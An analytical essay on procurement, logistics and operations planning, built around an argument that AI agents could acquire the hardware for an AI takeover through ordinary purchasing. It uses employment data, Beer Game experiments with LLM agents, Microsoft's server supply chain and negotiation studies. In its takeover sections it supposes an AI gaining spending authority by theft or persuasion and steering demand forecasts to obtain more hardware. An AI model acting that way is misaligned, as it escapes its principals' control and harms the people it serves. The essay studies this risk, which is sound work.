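# Procurement, Logistics and Operations Management as a Way for AI to Acquire Physical Resources

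## What buyers, logisticians and operations managers do, and the takeover argument built on it

Procurement is the process by which an organisation obtains goods and services, from stating a need to paying the supplier. Logistics is storing and moving what the organisation buys. Operations planning is deciding what to make, buy or move, how much, and by when. In a small firm the owner does all of this, while large firms employ purchasing agents, logisticians and operations managers.

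Buyers, logisticians and operations managers use an organization's money to get the physical things it needs. A company that wants ten thousand computer chips, a building to house them and the electricity to run them usually gets these from other companies. Its staff find sellers, agree terms, arrange transport and pay. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, could in principle do the same through the same commercial channels. It could obtain the same goods whether it was serving its employer, a thief or some aim of its own. An argument about AI takeover starts from that possibility.

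### Four occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) contains the most recent official count of these workers in the United States. The count covers May 2025 and excludes the self-employed.

| Occupation | Employees | Mean annual wage |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing managers | 84,320 | $156,360 |
| Buyers and purchasing agents | 491,430 | $83,770 |
| Logisticians | 251,040 | $89,730 |
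| General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | $134,940 |

Purchasing managers, buyers and logisticians together number about 827,000, slightly more than the country's electricians (757,220) and roughly half of one percent of the 155.5 million jobs in the survey. Multiplying headcounts by mean wages gives a total wage bill of about $77 billion a year.

The figure of 3.5 million for general and operations managers is an upper limit, because the category covers many kinds of work. My Next Move's *General & Operations Managers*, a federal careers page, describes people who set policy, run daily operations and plan the use of staff and materials, with duties too varied to classify under any one function such as purchasing. The job titles in WorldatWork's *Find Your Dream Job* include plant superintendent and store manager, and the tasks range from directing a purchasing department to working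 on a sales floor. Only some of these managers spend much of their time obtaining materials and equipment, and the official statistics don't show how many. The four rows also leave out some people who do similar work under other titles. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a separate category of 1,066,670 project management specialists, who coordinate the budgets, schedules and staffing of projects.

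The best public source on what these jobs involve is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which scores the importance of each task out of 100. O*NET OnLine's *Purchasing Agents, Except Wholesale, Retail, and Farm Products* gives the top score of 89 both to following the applicable laws and regulations and to preparing purchase orders, asking for bids and reviewing requisitions (internal requests to buy something). Negotiating and administering contracts scores 88, as does getting the best quality at the lowest price in the right amounts. Analysing price proposals and financial reports scores 84. The lowest score, 50, is for going to trade shows and conferences to meet other buyers.

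Purchasing managers sit a level above this. VaView's *Purchasing Managers*, a career site's copy of the O*NET task list, includes controlling the department's budget, hiring staff, writing purchasing policy, judging whether materials will be available in future, and checking contracts against company rules. Managers do much of this work in enterprise software. My Next Move's *Purchasing Managers* lists Microsoft Dynamics, Oracle PeopleSoft and SAP Ariba as typical tools.

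Logisticians are responsible for goods from acquisition through distribution to final disposal, according to Irvine Valley College's careers page *Logisticians*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Logisticians* also lists forecasting, matching supply to demand, allocating materials and acting as the link between an organisation and its suppliers. Logisticians move people and equipment as well as goods. Manufacturers employ 23% of them, and the federal government employs 16%, partly to supply the armed forces.

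None of these official sources predicts that these occupations will soon disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of logisticians to grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, and cites online shopping as a main cause. For general and operations managers, O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* shows a projected rise of 4%, from 3,712,900 to 3,876,800. These forecasts of human employment are hard to reconcile with any expectation that AI will soon take over most of the work. They are also weak evidence about what AI can do, since demand for a service can grow while machines do a larger share of the work.

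O*NET's survey of purchasing agents suggests that much of their work could be done at a screen. Of those surveyed, 96% use email every day, and the same share use the telephone every day. About nine in ten sit for more than half of their working time. Working with computers has an importance score of 83, compared with 16 for handling and moving objects and 15 for operating vehicles. However, 83% have face-to-face discussions every day. The survey question covers discussions with any individuals or teams, including colleagues, so it is unclear how many are needed to make a purchase and how many happen because people share an office.

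### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a company needs a standby diesel generator for a new building. The table follows the order through the procurement cycle. Each score is O*NET's importance rating for the purchasing agent task that most closely matches the step. The last column shows whether the step needs only a computer and phone or a person on site.

| Step | What happens | Nearest task score | Where |
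|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The facilities team asks for a generator; the buyer checks that the firm has no spare | 89 | Computer |
| Specification | Buyer and engineer fix the output, voltage, noise limit and dimensions | 63 | Computer, once someone has measured the site |
| Supplier search | The buyer lists makers and dealers and looks into their record, capacity and finances | 75 | Computer; sometimes a factory visit |
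| Quotation | Several firms receive the specification and reply with prices, delivery dates and warranties | 89 | Computer |
| Negotiation | The two sides bargain over price, payment stages and penalties for lateness | 88 | Computer; sometimes a meeting |
| Contract | Someone with power to bind the company signs, or issues a purchase order | 88 | Computer |
| Delivery | The buyer tracks the shipment and books a crane; a crew unloads the machine | 69 | Tracking by computer, unloading on site |
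| Inspection | A technician checks the generator against the specification and runs it under load | 41 | Person on site |
| Payment | Accounts staff match the invoice to the order and the delivery record, then release the money | none | Computer |

On an ordinary day, seven of the nine steps can be done from a desk, all except delivery and inspection. Specification needs a site visit, though, if nobody has yet measured the space, the access road or the existing wiring.

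Counting steps slightly overstates the importance of desk work, though, because the desk steps depend on what people on site report. Accounts staff release payment for a generator because a record shows that it arrived and passed its test. If the person on the loading dock signed for the wrong model, every later desk step will go smoothly and the company will still have the wrong generator. A buyer can reduce this risk by hiring an inspection firm, asking for the maker's test certificates or watching a test by video. Each of these still relies on somebody who is physically present, and the buyer must choose that person and decide how far to trust the report.

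The importance scores have a similar limit. Inspecting equipment, structures or materials scores only 41 for purchasing agents and visiting suppliers' plants scores 56, but these are averages over people who buy everything from cleaning services to machine tools. Buyers have little reason to inspect printer paper in person, while for a large, custom-made machine the inspection can decide whether the purchase was worth anything. The scores also rate importance within one occupation, so they leave out steps that belong to other jobs. For example, the only payments on the purchasing agent's list are duty and freight charges, and unloading is not on it.

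A large construction project repeats this cycle thousands of times, with orders that depend on one another. The generator is no use until its concrete base has set, but it may delay the whole building if it arrives late. Much of an operations manager's skill lies in sequencing these purchases.

### Why a takeover might need goods that are for sale

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Lasting control would depend on physical resources, because an AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until computer chips run it. The supply of chips and electricity determines how many copies can run at once and how fast they work. People currently own that supply and can switch it off.

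An AI system aiming at lasting control would therefore have reasons to want more hardware, and hardware that humans could less easily interfere with. More chips would let more copies work at once on tasks such as research, persuasion or hacking. Robots and factories would let those copies act on the physical world without relying on people. Chips fail, cooling pumps wear out and power stations need fuel and repairs, so an AI system that had defeated its human opponents but could not replace failed parts would keep control only until its spares ran out. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

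For these reasons, many takeover scenarios include a physical buildout of data centres, power supply, factories and robots that would give AI systems more capacity to act. This buildout could happen openly, and humans could start it. Companies already build data centres for profit, and an AI could use them in a takeover. Other scenarios involve little or no buildout beforehand. An AI might work through a human government it controlled, or seize existing data centres, and leave construction until later. The argument below applies to scenarios in which AI systems have to obtain physical things they do not yet have.

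### The argument in premises

1. In many scenarios, AI takeover needs a physical buildout.
2. A physical buildout consists largely of things that are for sale: chips, generators, transformers, land, building materials, machine tools, and the services of the firms that put them together.
3. Obtaining such things, in the right quantities and in time, is work that companies already pay people to do.
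4. AI that automates the economy will do that work, because the work is part of the economy.
5. So AI that automates the economy will be able to obtain most of what a physical buildout consists of.
6. So AI that automates the economy will have much of what a takeover needs.

The argument is appealing because it relies little on exotic abilities. Many accounts of AI risk depend on a system inventing a new weapon or breaking into a military network, and one can doubt that any AI will manage it. This argument involves an ability that hundreds of thousands of people of ordinary talent use every working day. AI would also gain it without anyone setting out to create something dangerous. US employers alone spend about $77 billion a year on wages for buyers, purchasing managers and logisticians, so software firms have a clear commercial reason to build AI that does these jobs.

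Premises 2 and 4 are less definite than they seem. In premise 2, "largely" could refer to the share of a project's cost, working hours, or difficulty, and these may differ greatly. A component can be a small part of the budget and still stop the project if only one factory makes it. Premise 4 applies only to AI that is good enough to automate the economy. It includes no date for such AI and no claim that present systems are close to it. A reader can accept the premise as nearly true by definition and still think such AI is a long way off.

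Step 6 goes further than step 5 and requires the extra assumption that obtaining the parts is a large share of the whole task, compared with work such as installing them, defending them or overcoming the people who object.

### Skill, authority and motive

The word "able" in step 5 can mean at least two things. An AI may have the skill to buy, which means it can write the specification, find the supplier and get a fair price. It may have the authority to spend, which means it has some money at its disposal and suppliers will treat its signature as binding. A takeover also requires a motive to misuse that skill or authority.

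People often have buying skill, the authority to spend or the willingness to steal without having the other two. A retired buyer from a chip company still has the skill but no longer has company money to spend. A new employee with a company card can spend without knowing much about buying. Most experienced purchasing agents have both skill and authority and steal nothing. Employers seem well aware of the difference. My Next Move lists integrity first among the personal qualities for purchasing managers, ahead of attention to detail. The amount of authority varies. In the O*NET OnLine survey, half of purchasing agents have a lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision, 36% have some, and 14% have only limited freedom.

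An AI model gains skill through training, and every copy of the model has that skill. Researchers can measure it with tasks taken from real occupations. Premises 3 and 4 are about this skill and support conclusions only about it.

Delegated authority is the power to spend or sign on an organisation's behalf. The organisation grants this power to a person or system and can limit or withdraw it. It can also add guardrails, which are fixed limits on what an AI agent may do, such as a spending cap. An AI buyer with a $500 cap cannot order power transformers within that limit, however capable it is. But skill can help an agent gain authority. An agent that must ask a human to approve every order saves its employer little labour, so firms that automate purchasing have a reason to raise the cap as the agent proves reliable. A skilled agent without authority might also try to get some by earning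 its own money, stealing a password or persuading someone who can sign.

The premises do not specify the AI's motive. An AI that buys chips as its owner wishes and one that plans to use them against its owner could have the same skill and spending limit, and could send the same purchase order. The counterparty (the other side of the deal, such as a supplier, bank, landlord or utility) would have little evidence to tell them apart. A supplier normally checks whether the order is valid and whether the buyer can pay. The motive might also come from a person who directs the AI. The result could then be fraud or even a coup, but it would be a takeover in the sense above only if AI systems ended up in control.

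## Planning what to order, how much and when

Before a buyer can send a purchase order, an operations planner has to work out what to order, how much and when. This takes skill but no authority to spend. The skill is also one of the easier ones to measure, because bad planning leads to excess stock or missed deliveries, and the cost of each can be estimated in money.

### From a target to dated orders

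Take an invented example. A company wants to start assembling 1,000 servers, the computers that fill a data centre, in week 52. The planner starts from the bill of materials, which is the list of parts, with quantities, that one unit of a product needs. If each server needs 8 AI chips, the gross requirement is 8,000 chips. The company has 1,200 of them in stock, and a supplier is due to deliver another 2,000 before week 52. The planner subtracts both:

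net requirement = gross requirement − stock on hand − orders already due

net requirement = 8,000 − 1,200 − 2,000 = 4,800 chips

The date of the order depends on the lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. Here it is 30 weeks:

order date = date needed − lead time = week 52 − 30 weeks = week 22

The planner does the same for every other part on the list.

| Part | Per server | Gross requirement | In stock | Already due | To order | Lead time | Order in |
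|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 8 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 4,800 | 30 weeks | Week 22 |
| Power supplies | 4 | 4,000 | 500 | 0 | 3,500 | 12 weeks | Week 40 |
| Network cards | 2 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 8 weeks | No order |

If a customer wanted finished servers in week 52 and assembly took three weeks, the company would need the chips by week 49 and would have to order them 30 weeks earlier, in week 19. For a complicated product, planners work backwards like this through several layers of parts. They call this calculation material requirements planning, and companies have used software for it since the 1960s.

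The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be wrong. Suppose 200 of the chips in stock turn out to be faulty. The company then cannot finish 25 of the servers. Or suppose the supplier takes 38 weeks instead of 30. In week 52 the company has only 3,200 chips, enough for 400 servers. The other 600 servers wait until week 60, while the power supplies bought for them sit in a warehouse. The formula would not have caught either problem, but a planner might have by checking the stock, phoning the supplier or remembering that this supplier is usually late.

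### Ordering when demand is uncertain

The server example had a fixed target. Companies often face demand that they can only forecast, such as the number of disk drives that will fail in a data centre next month. Many of them use the order-up-to rule. At each review of its stock, the company sets a target:

target = expected demand over the lead time and review period + safety stock

Safety stock is a reserve for times when demand is unusually high. The planner compares the target with the inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus goods on order, minus goods still owed to customers. The planner then orders the difference, or nothing if the position is already above the target. The target includes demand during the review period because today's order has to last until the next review's order arrives.

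Suppose a data centre uses about 100 replacement drives a week, reviews its stock weekly and waits three weeks for a delivery. The drives on hand and on order must then cover four weeks of demand, which is expected to be 400 drives. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20 and is independent from week to week, demand over four weeks has a standard deviation of 20 × √4 = 40. If demand also follows a normal distribution, a reserve of 1.65 standard deviations, or 66 drives, keeps the chance of running out in any one cycle to about 5%. The target is therefore 466 drives. With 150 on the shelf and 200 on order, the planner orders 116 more. A planner who forgot the 200 on order would order 316, and might well repeat the mistake the following week.

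Even when a planner applies the rule correctly, the company's orders can swing more than its own demand. Suppose demand has been steady at 100 drives a week and jumps to 120. The planner's new forecast is the average of the old forecast and the latest demand, so it rises to 110. The target covers four weeks, so it rises by 40. The company orders 120 drives to replace those it used and another 40 to reach the new target, 160 in all. If its supplier follows the same rule, the supplier sees orders jump from 100 to 160 and orders 280 from its own supplier. That company in turn orders 640, more than six times the original 100, although the use of drives rose only 20%.

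This growth of swings as orders pass up a supply chain from customer to factory is the bullwhip effect. The usual measure is a ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of orders ÷ variance of demand

A ratio above 1 means that the company's orders vary more than the demand it faces. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, worked out how fast the variance grows in a simplified chain where every company follows the order-up-to rule. At each stage it grows by at least a factor of:

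Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the newest week. The disk drive example has θ = 4 and λ = 0.5, which makes Γ about 10.3. Cutting λ to 0.1 lowers Γ to about 2, but the company then reacts late to real changes in demand. The model assumes that demand varies independently from week to week and that companies can place negative orders, so real chains will not match these figures exactly.

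Forecasting is only one cause of the bullwhip effect. Buyers also make it worse by ordering in large batches, stocking up when prices fall, and asking for more than they need when they expect a supplier to ration scarce goods.

### The Beer Game with AI agents

Management teachers have used a simulation called the Beer Game since the 1960s to show students how this happens. Four players run a supply chain for beer, in which a factory supplies a distributor, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Each week, the players decide only how many cases to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players cannot talk to one another. Orders take time to travel, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. Each unsold case costs $0.50 a week to hold, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1 a week. All four players aim to keep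 the chain's total cost low.

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents. Each week, every agent receives a short text giving its stock, its backlog, the latest incoming order, its own last order and its last delivery, and it replies with its next order. In the standard game, customers want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Demand changes only once, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the delays and the other players.

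The human results came from 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Long and colleagues left out one group, which had run up a cost of $208,920. The other eleven averaged $3,207 over a 20-week game. Here are the average costs for four of the AI models in the same 20-week game:

| Setup | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $7,093 | $2,142 | $2,080 | $728 |
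| Budget cap | $4,351 | $1,608 | $1,235 | $708 |
| Shared demand data | $4,383 | $1,765 | $1,559 | $678 |
| Budget cap and shared data | not reported | $1,596 | $1,063 | $652 |

The best AI result, $652, is 80% below the student average, but four groups that each spent over $4,700 raise that average considerably. The AI result is 62% below the median group's $1,735 and only slightly below the best group's $695.50. So the best agents played, on average, about as well as the best students, and most student groups did much worse. Using students is probably not a serious problem, since earlier experiments that Long and colleagues cite found that experienced managers get similar results in this game.

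The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Llama 3.3 70B, by the paper's account an older and much larger model than Llama 4 Maverick, did worst, with a cost of $11,743. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The best performer was a Qwen model with three or four billion parameters, small enough to run without a large data centre. (Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their results table.)

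A budget cap, which stops an agent from ordering more than its funds allow, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. The cap works mainly by preventing panic orders. An agent that has run out of beer may place a huge order, which the next agent up the chain will take as a sign of enormous demand.

Sharing data also helped, within limits. Long and colleagues added an orchestrator, a fifth agent that sees the whole chain and passes on selected information without placing orders. When it told every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%. When it added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of the swings, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing figures on stock and goods on order gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The order-up-to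 rule needs exactly those figures, so this result suggests that the agents were not following anything like it.

The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Asking for the lowest weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of the lowest total cost, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. In Long and colleagues' detailed results, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and cut them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, although they describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible. A company would have reason to worry if a small change in a planner's instructions could raise its costs by 70%.

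### Why identical games produced different orders

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported that systems using the newer models overcame the bullwhip effect. But in the 2026 paper, Long and colleagues ran each setup 30 times over 25 weeks, with the same customer demand, rules and instructions every time, and the results varied widely.

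| Model, 25-week game | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The third column matters because a company runs its supply chain only once. An agent that usually orders sensibly but sometimes orders far too much can tie up a year's budget in one bad month.

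Long and colleagues call this pattern "agent bullwhip". It describes how much the same role's orders in the same week vary across repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect describes how orders vary from week to week within one game. With Qwen in all four roles, the retailer's orders differed only slightly from game to game, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most. The differences also grew over time, because a slightly unusual order in week 3, for example, leaves an agent with different stock in week 6 and a different decision to make.

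The variance of an agent's orders therefore comes partly from changes in customer demand and partly from the agent giving different answers in the same situation. A spreadsheet that applies the order-up-to rule has none of the second kind of variance, because the same numbers always produce the same order. To isolate this kind in the AI agents, Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases a week. Orders still varied from run to run, and again they varied more further up the supply chain.

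A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and take the most frequent reply. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 replies for each order. Neither number of replies noticeably reduced the variation, and taking the median reply gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model has no stable method for managing stock. It overreacts to a backlog and overlooks goods already on their way. If most of the 100 replies contain the same mistake, the vote will return that mistake. This explains the high costs well but the differences between runs less well, since a shared mistake should come out the same every time. Perhaps the replies sometimes split almost evenly between two very different orders, so the winner changes between runs.

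Whatever its source, a small inconsistency can be enough. In the simplified chain above, suppose each agent adds random variation with variance σ² to its target. The resulting variance in orders at stage k is then at least:

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

If Γ is 2, this comes to 2σ² for the retailer, 6σ² for the wholesaler, 14σ² for the distributor and 30σ² for the factory. Voting can lower σ², but the supply chain still multiplies the variance that remains.

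Further training worked much better than voting. Long and colleagues had the Qwen model play batches of simulated games with random demand. The training procedure compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs for the same role in the same week of the other games, and made the model favor decisions that led to lower costs over those that led to higher costs. After training, the average cost in the standard game fell from $1,585 to $952, and no order reached 100 cases even without a budget cap. For comparison, the cheapest student group in the 25-week game spent $1,582.50.

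This training pooled the experience of all four roles in one model, and a separate copy then played each role with only that role's information. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, orders stayed erratic and the total cost was higher than with no training. They conclude that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole chain. But their most successful version also scored each decision on that role's own costs, so pooling the experience may have mattered more than the scoring. Either way, a company that controls several stages could use the method more easily than independent companies, which would find it hard to copy without sharing data.

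The budget cap was a cheaper alternative. It cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The cap limited total spending to twice total customer demand, a figure the researchers knew but a real company would have to guess. Still, the result slightly complicates the idea that companies will want to loosen their agents' guardrails. The limit saved money with the untrained models, which would give a company a commercial reason to keep it, but that reason would be weaker with the further-trained model, where the limit added little.

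### What the game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier at each stage and fixed delivery times. The supplier behind the factory never runs out. Nobody has to combine hundreds of parts, pay more for faster shipping, or check whether a delivery matches its label. The agents do not look for suppliers or bargain with them. Real companies also depend on their suppliers' suppliers, which they may not know about. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single participant sees all of these connections.

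Another weakness of the comparison with students is that a company automating its beer orders would normally use planning software, which applies rules like the order-up-to rule cheaply and consistently. The game is therefore better evidence that language models can act sensibly in a system with delays than that they improve on existing tools. However, the agents in the table above ran on small or inexpensive models, and the large gains between generations suggest that stronger models would do better.

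### How Microsoft plans its servers

Microsoft's cloud business is a more direct test because it uses AI and optimisation software to supply the kind of hardware a physical buildout would need. Its supply chain serves more than 400 data centres. The chain has over 200 suppliers and more than 29 factories and hubs, according to *AI-Driven Supply Chain* (Bitiukov, 2026), a presentation by a director of the unit that runs it.

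Microsoft says it starts planning nearly two years before hardware reaches a data centre. Long-term forecasts guide its decisions to open data centres and sign supplier contracts, and staff get internal approval for the spending. In the next phase, fulfilment, the company assigns hardware to thousands of requests each quarter from outside customers and internal services such as Office. Finally, staff decide where in the building to put each rack of servers.

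| Decision | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| How much capacity to build and which contracts to sign | Helps with forecasts and simulations | Make the commitments and approve the money |
| Which supplier and data centre will serve each request, and when | Produces a plan | Check the plan, adjust it if necessary and see that staff carry it out |
| Where each rack will stand | Suggests a position | Accept or reject the suggestion |

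Until 2020, Microsoft planned fulfilment by hand in spreadsheets. The Intelligent Fulfillment Service, which replaced them, uses optimisation to search for the plan with the lowest total cost of shipping and delay, within limits on stock, power, floor space and the labour available at each data centre. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) puts the input at around 500 megabytes of data. To build the system, the developers first talked to planners to learn the many unwritten rules they had been following, then expressed those rules mathematically.

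Microsoft reports that the system halved fulfilment time and saves tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even several hundred million dollars would be less than 1% of the $145 billion that Microsoft spent on capital investment in its latest fiscal year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Eyes Massive Data Center Push To Triple Computing Power*. INFORMS (2026), the operations research association that gave Microsoft an award for the system, also named the chip designer NVIDIA as a finalist for optimising its own supply chain.

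Mathematical optimisation software, which is older than language models and works differently, chooses the plan, and the language model mainly explains it. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A planner might ask how much more it would cost to deliver some servers a week earlier. The language model turns the question into a small change to the mathematical problem, the optimisation software solves the changed problem, and the language model puts the result into plain English. Planners used to send such questions to engineers and wait an average of two and a half days, but they now get an answer almost at once.

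The assistant was about 90% accurate with GPT-4, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that it saved planners 23% of the time they spent investigating fulfilment decisions. INFORMS describes the 23% as a cut in the fulfilment team's whole workload, which would be a much larger gain. The first account is probably right, since it comes from people who worked on the system.

A second tool compares each new demand plan with the previous one. It reports who changed what and why, and flags likely errors for planners to review. This work used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. Executives still use the results to check that the plan fits the budget.

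These tools save time, but they also make human approval depend partly on AI explanations. A planner who cannot follow a plan with thousands of linked decisions asks an AI assistant to explain it before approving it. People still have the final say over fulfilment, but the protection this gives depends on whether they could notice a bad plan that came with a plausible explanation. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten is a reason for some doubt, even without any bad intent.

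In mid-2025, Simchi-Levi and colleagues also reported that language models could set up the mathematics for a simple supply chain from a plain-English description, but not reliably for a complex industrial one. Models have improved since then. Simchi-Levi and colleagues said they lacked good tools for the separate problem of checking whether a model-written formulation has left out an important constraint.

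Microsoft's researchers have also worked on the timing of infrastructure. Staff have to prepare a data centre before servers arrive, without knowing exactly what customers will want. In *Efficient Cloud Server Deployment Under Demand Uncertainty*, Liu, Mellou and colleagues developed a method that chooses the preparation work first and plans the server deliveries once demand becomes clear. Tests on real records from Microsoft's cloud showed that it could have produced sizeable savings, though savings in daily use may differ.

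### Where people accept or reject the software's choice

The best public evidence on how often people follow the software comes from rack placement. A rack is a steel frame full of servers, and moving one is so disruptive that its first placement is effectively permanent. Poor placement strands power, leaving the building with electrical capacity that no free floor space can use. Baxi, Cummings and colleagues built software that suggests a position for each new group of racks and leaves the decision to the data-centre manager (*Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers*, 2025).

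Baxi and colleagues tried the first version in 13 data centres from late 2021. It lacked information about which rooms were unavailable and which rows other teams had reserved. They added a form on which managers gave their reasons for each rejection, and used the answers to improve the software. Managers accepted 35% of suggestions in April 2023 and over 60% by July. When managers disagreed, they often changed only the details, and they kept the suggested room for 80% to 90% of placements.

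Baxi and colleagues compared 49 data centres over 11 months and estimate that moving from no use of the suggestions to full use would reduce the growth in stranded power by about 3 percentage points in an average data centre. A second method, which matched data centres with similar characteristics, gave 1 to 2 points. Both analyses allowed for differences such as size and how full each building was at the start. But nobody assigned the software at random. Managers may have accepted more suggestions in buildings that were easier to fill, so the true effect could be smaller.

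Microsoft has since added many AI agents to this older software. Bitiukov lists more than 70 agents and apps as of April 2026, with a goal of over 100 by the end of the year. Judging by their names, they cover much of the work in this section, including demand planning, power planning, spare parts and comparison of bills of materials. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*, from about the same time, reports more than 25 agents, so the two sources probably define an agent differently. One of the agents it describes, CargoPilot, compares routes, costs and carbon emissions and recommends how to ship goods.

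AI reportedly saves Microsoft's logistics operation hundreds of hours a month. Saving 500 hours, for example, would equal the work of about three full-time employees at 160 hours each, which is not much for a supply chain of this size. Bitiukov describes a progression from agents that each handle one task, to semi-autonomous chains of agents, to a system that runs whole processes by itself. The modest saving suggests that most of the agents were still at an early stage of this progression in spring 2026.

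Executives still make the largest planning decisions, and they also make mistakes. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft paused some data-centre projects around early 2025 because its leaders feared building too much. Server shortages then got worse, and the retailer Temu took a major contract to Oracle because Microsoft could not supply enough capacity where Temu wanted it. Microsoft now plans to expand from about 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to more than 38 by 2032. Recovering 1 to 3 percentage points of stranded power across all 12 gigawatts would yield at most 0.36 gigawatts, while the expansion would add about 26. An AI system that wanted more hardware would therefore gain far more from influencing the demand forecasts behind such an expansion than from controlling where the racks go.

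## Finding suppliers and negotiating with them

A buyer who plans to have 3,500 power supplies by week 52 still has to find suitable suppliers, send them a request for quotation (the document used to request prices), compare the replies, bargain and award the order.

The lowest price is not always the best bid. Suppose three suppliers reply, and each week of delay costs the company $20,000:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
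|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $200 | $190 | $195 |
| Price for 3,500 | $700,000 | $665,000 | $682,500 |
| Weeks late | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of delay | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Total | $700,000 | $705,000 | $682,500 |

Supplier C appears cheapest, at $17,500 less than A. Suppose the company has never bought from C, and a faulty batch would delay the servers by four weeks, at a cost of $80,000. C is then the better choice only if the chance of a faulty batch is below about 22%. Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but somebody still has to estimate how reliable C is, because the quotations don't include that.

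AI already does much of the work of looking up parts and suppliers. *AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) collects accounts from people in the trade, including Jenson G Sam, a supply chain analyst who handled requests for quotation for an American client. He reported that AI, given only a part number, could name the manufacturer, pull specifications from datasheets and check several distributors' listings at once.

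Most research on AI negotiators starts with two parties already matched, so there is much better evidence on bargaining than on finding a supplier. Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending-machine business, is an exception because the AI also has to find its suppliers.

### Surplus and reservation prices

A reservation price is the worst price at which a party would still agree to a deal. In the example, the company can buy from A at $200, so it should pay C no more than that, leaving aside the risk of faults. Suppose C would lose money below $185. The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices:

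surplus = $200 − $185 = $15 per unit, or $52,500 for 3,500 units

At $195, the buyer gets $5 of the $15 gain on each unit and C gets $10. At $180, C would lose $5 per unit. Such a contract, which loses money for a party that accepts it, is called individually irrational.

Reservation prices depend heavily on the alternatives. If A sold out and the next best offer was $230, the company's reservation price with C would rise to $230, and C could charge more for the same part.

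Negotiating terms other than price can increase the total gain from a deal, while haggling over price only divides it. For example, paying early may cost a rich buyer very little and be worth a lot to a supplier that is short of cash, so both can benefit if the supplier lowers its price in return.

### Nine models bargain over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how well AI agents create and divide surplus in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which.

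buyer's profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity

An extra unit is worth making if it has at least a one-in-two chance of selling, so the best order equals average demand. A high-demand buyer who orders 80 units will sell about 76 on average, because demand sometimes falls short. Those sales bring in about $4,560 and the 80 units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of about $2,160. With low demand the surplus is about $960, and a low-demand buyer who agreed to pay $2,300 for 40 units would expect to lose about $140.

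Bargaining is harder because only the buyer knows its own demand. A buyer with high demand gains by pretending it is low, since the seller may then accept less, while a buyer with low demand wants to prove it.

The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and delay shrinks each side's payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, profit agreed in round three counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its face value. Liang and Xu told the agents the costs, prices and odds, and instructed them to reject any contract that would lose them money, but did not tell them what to offer.

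Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard solution from game theory in which each side plays its best response to the other's strategy and updates its beliefs consistently after every offer. Players who followed it would agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which the same model played both sides:

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus captured | Surplus after discounting | Irrational contracts |
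|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
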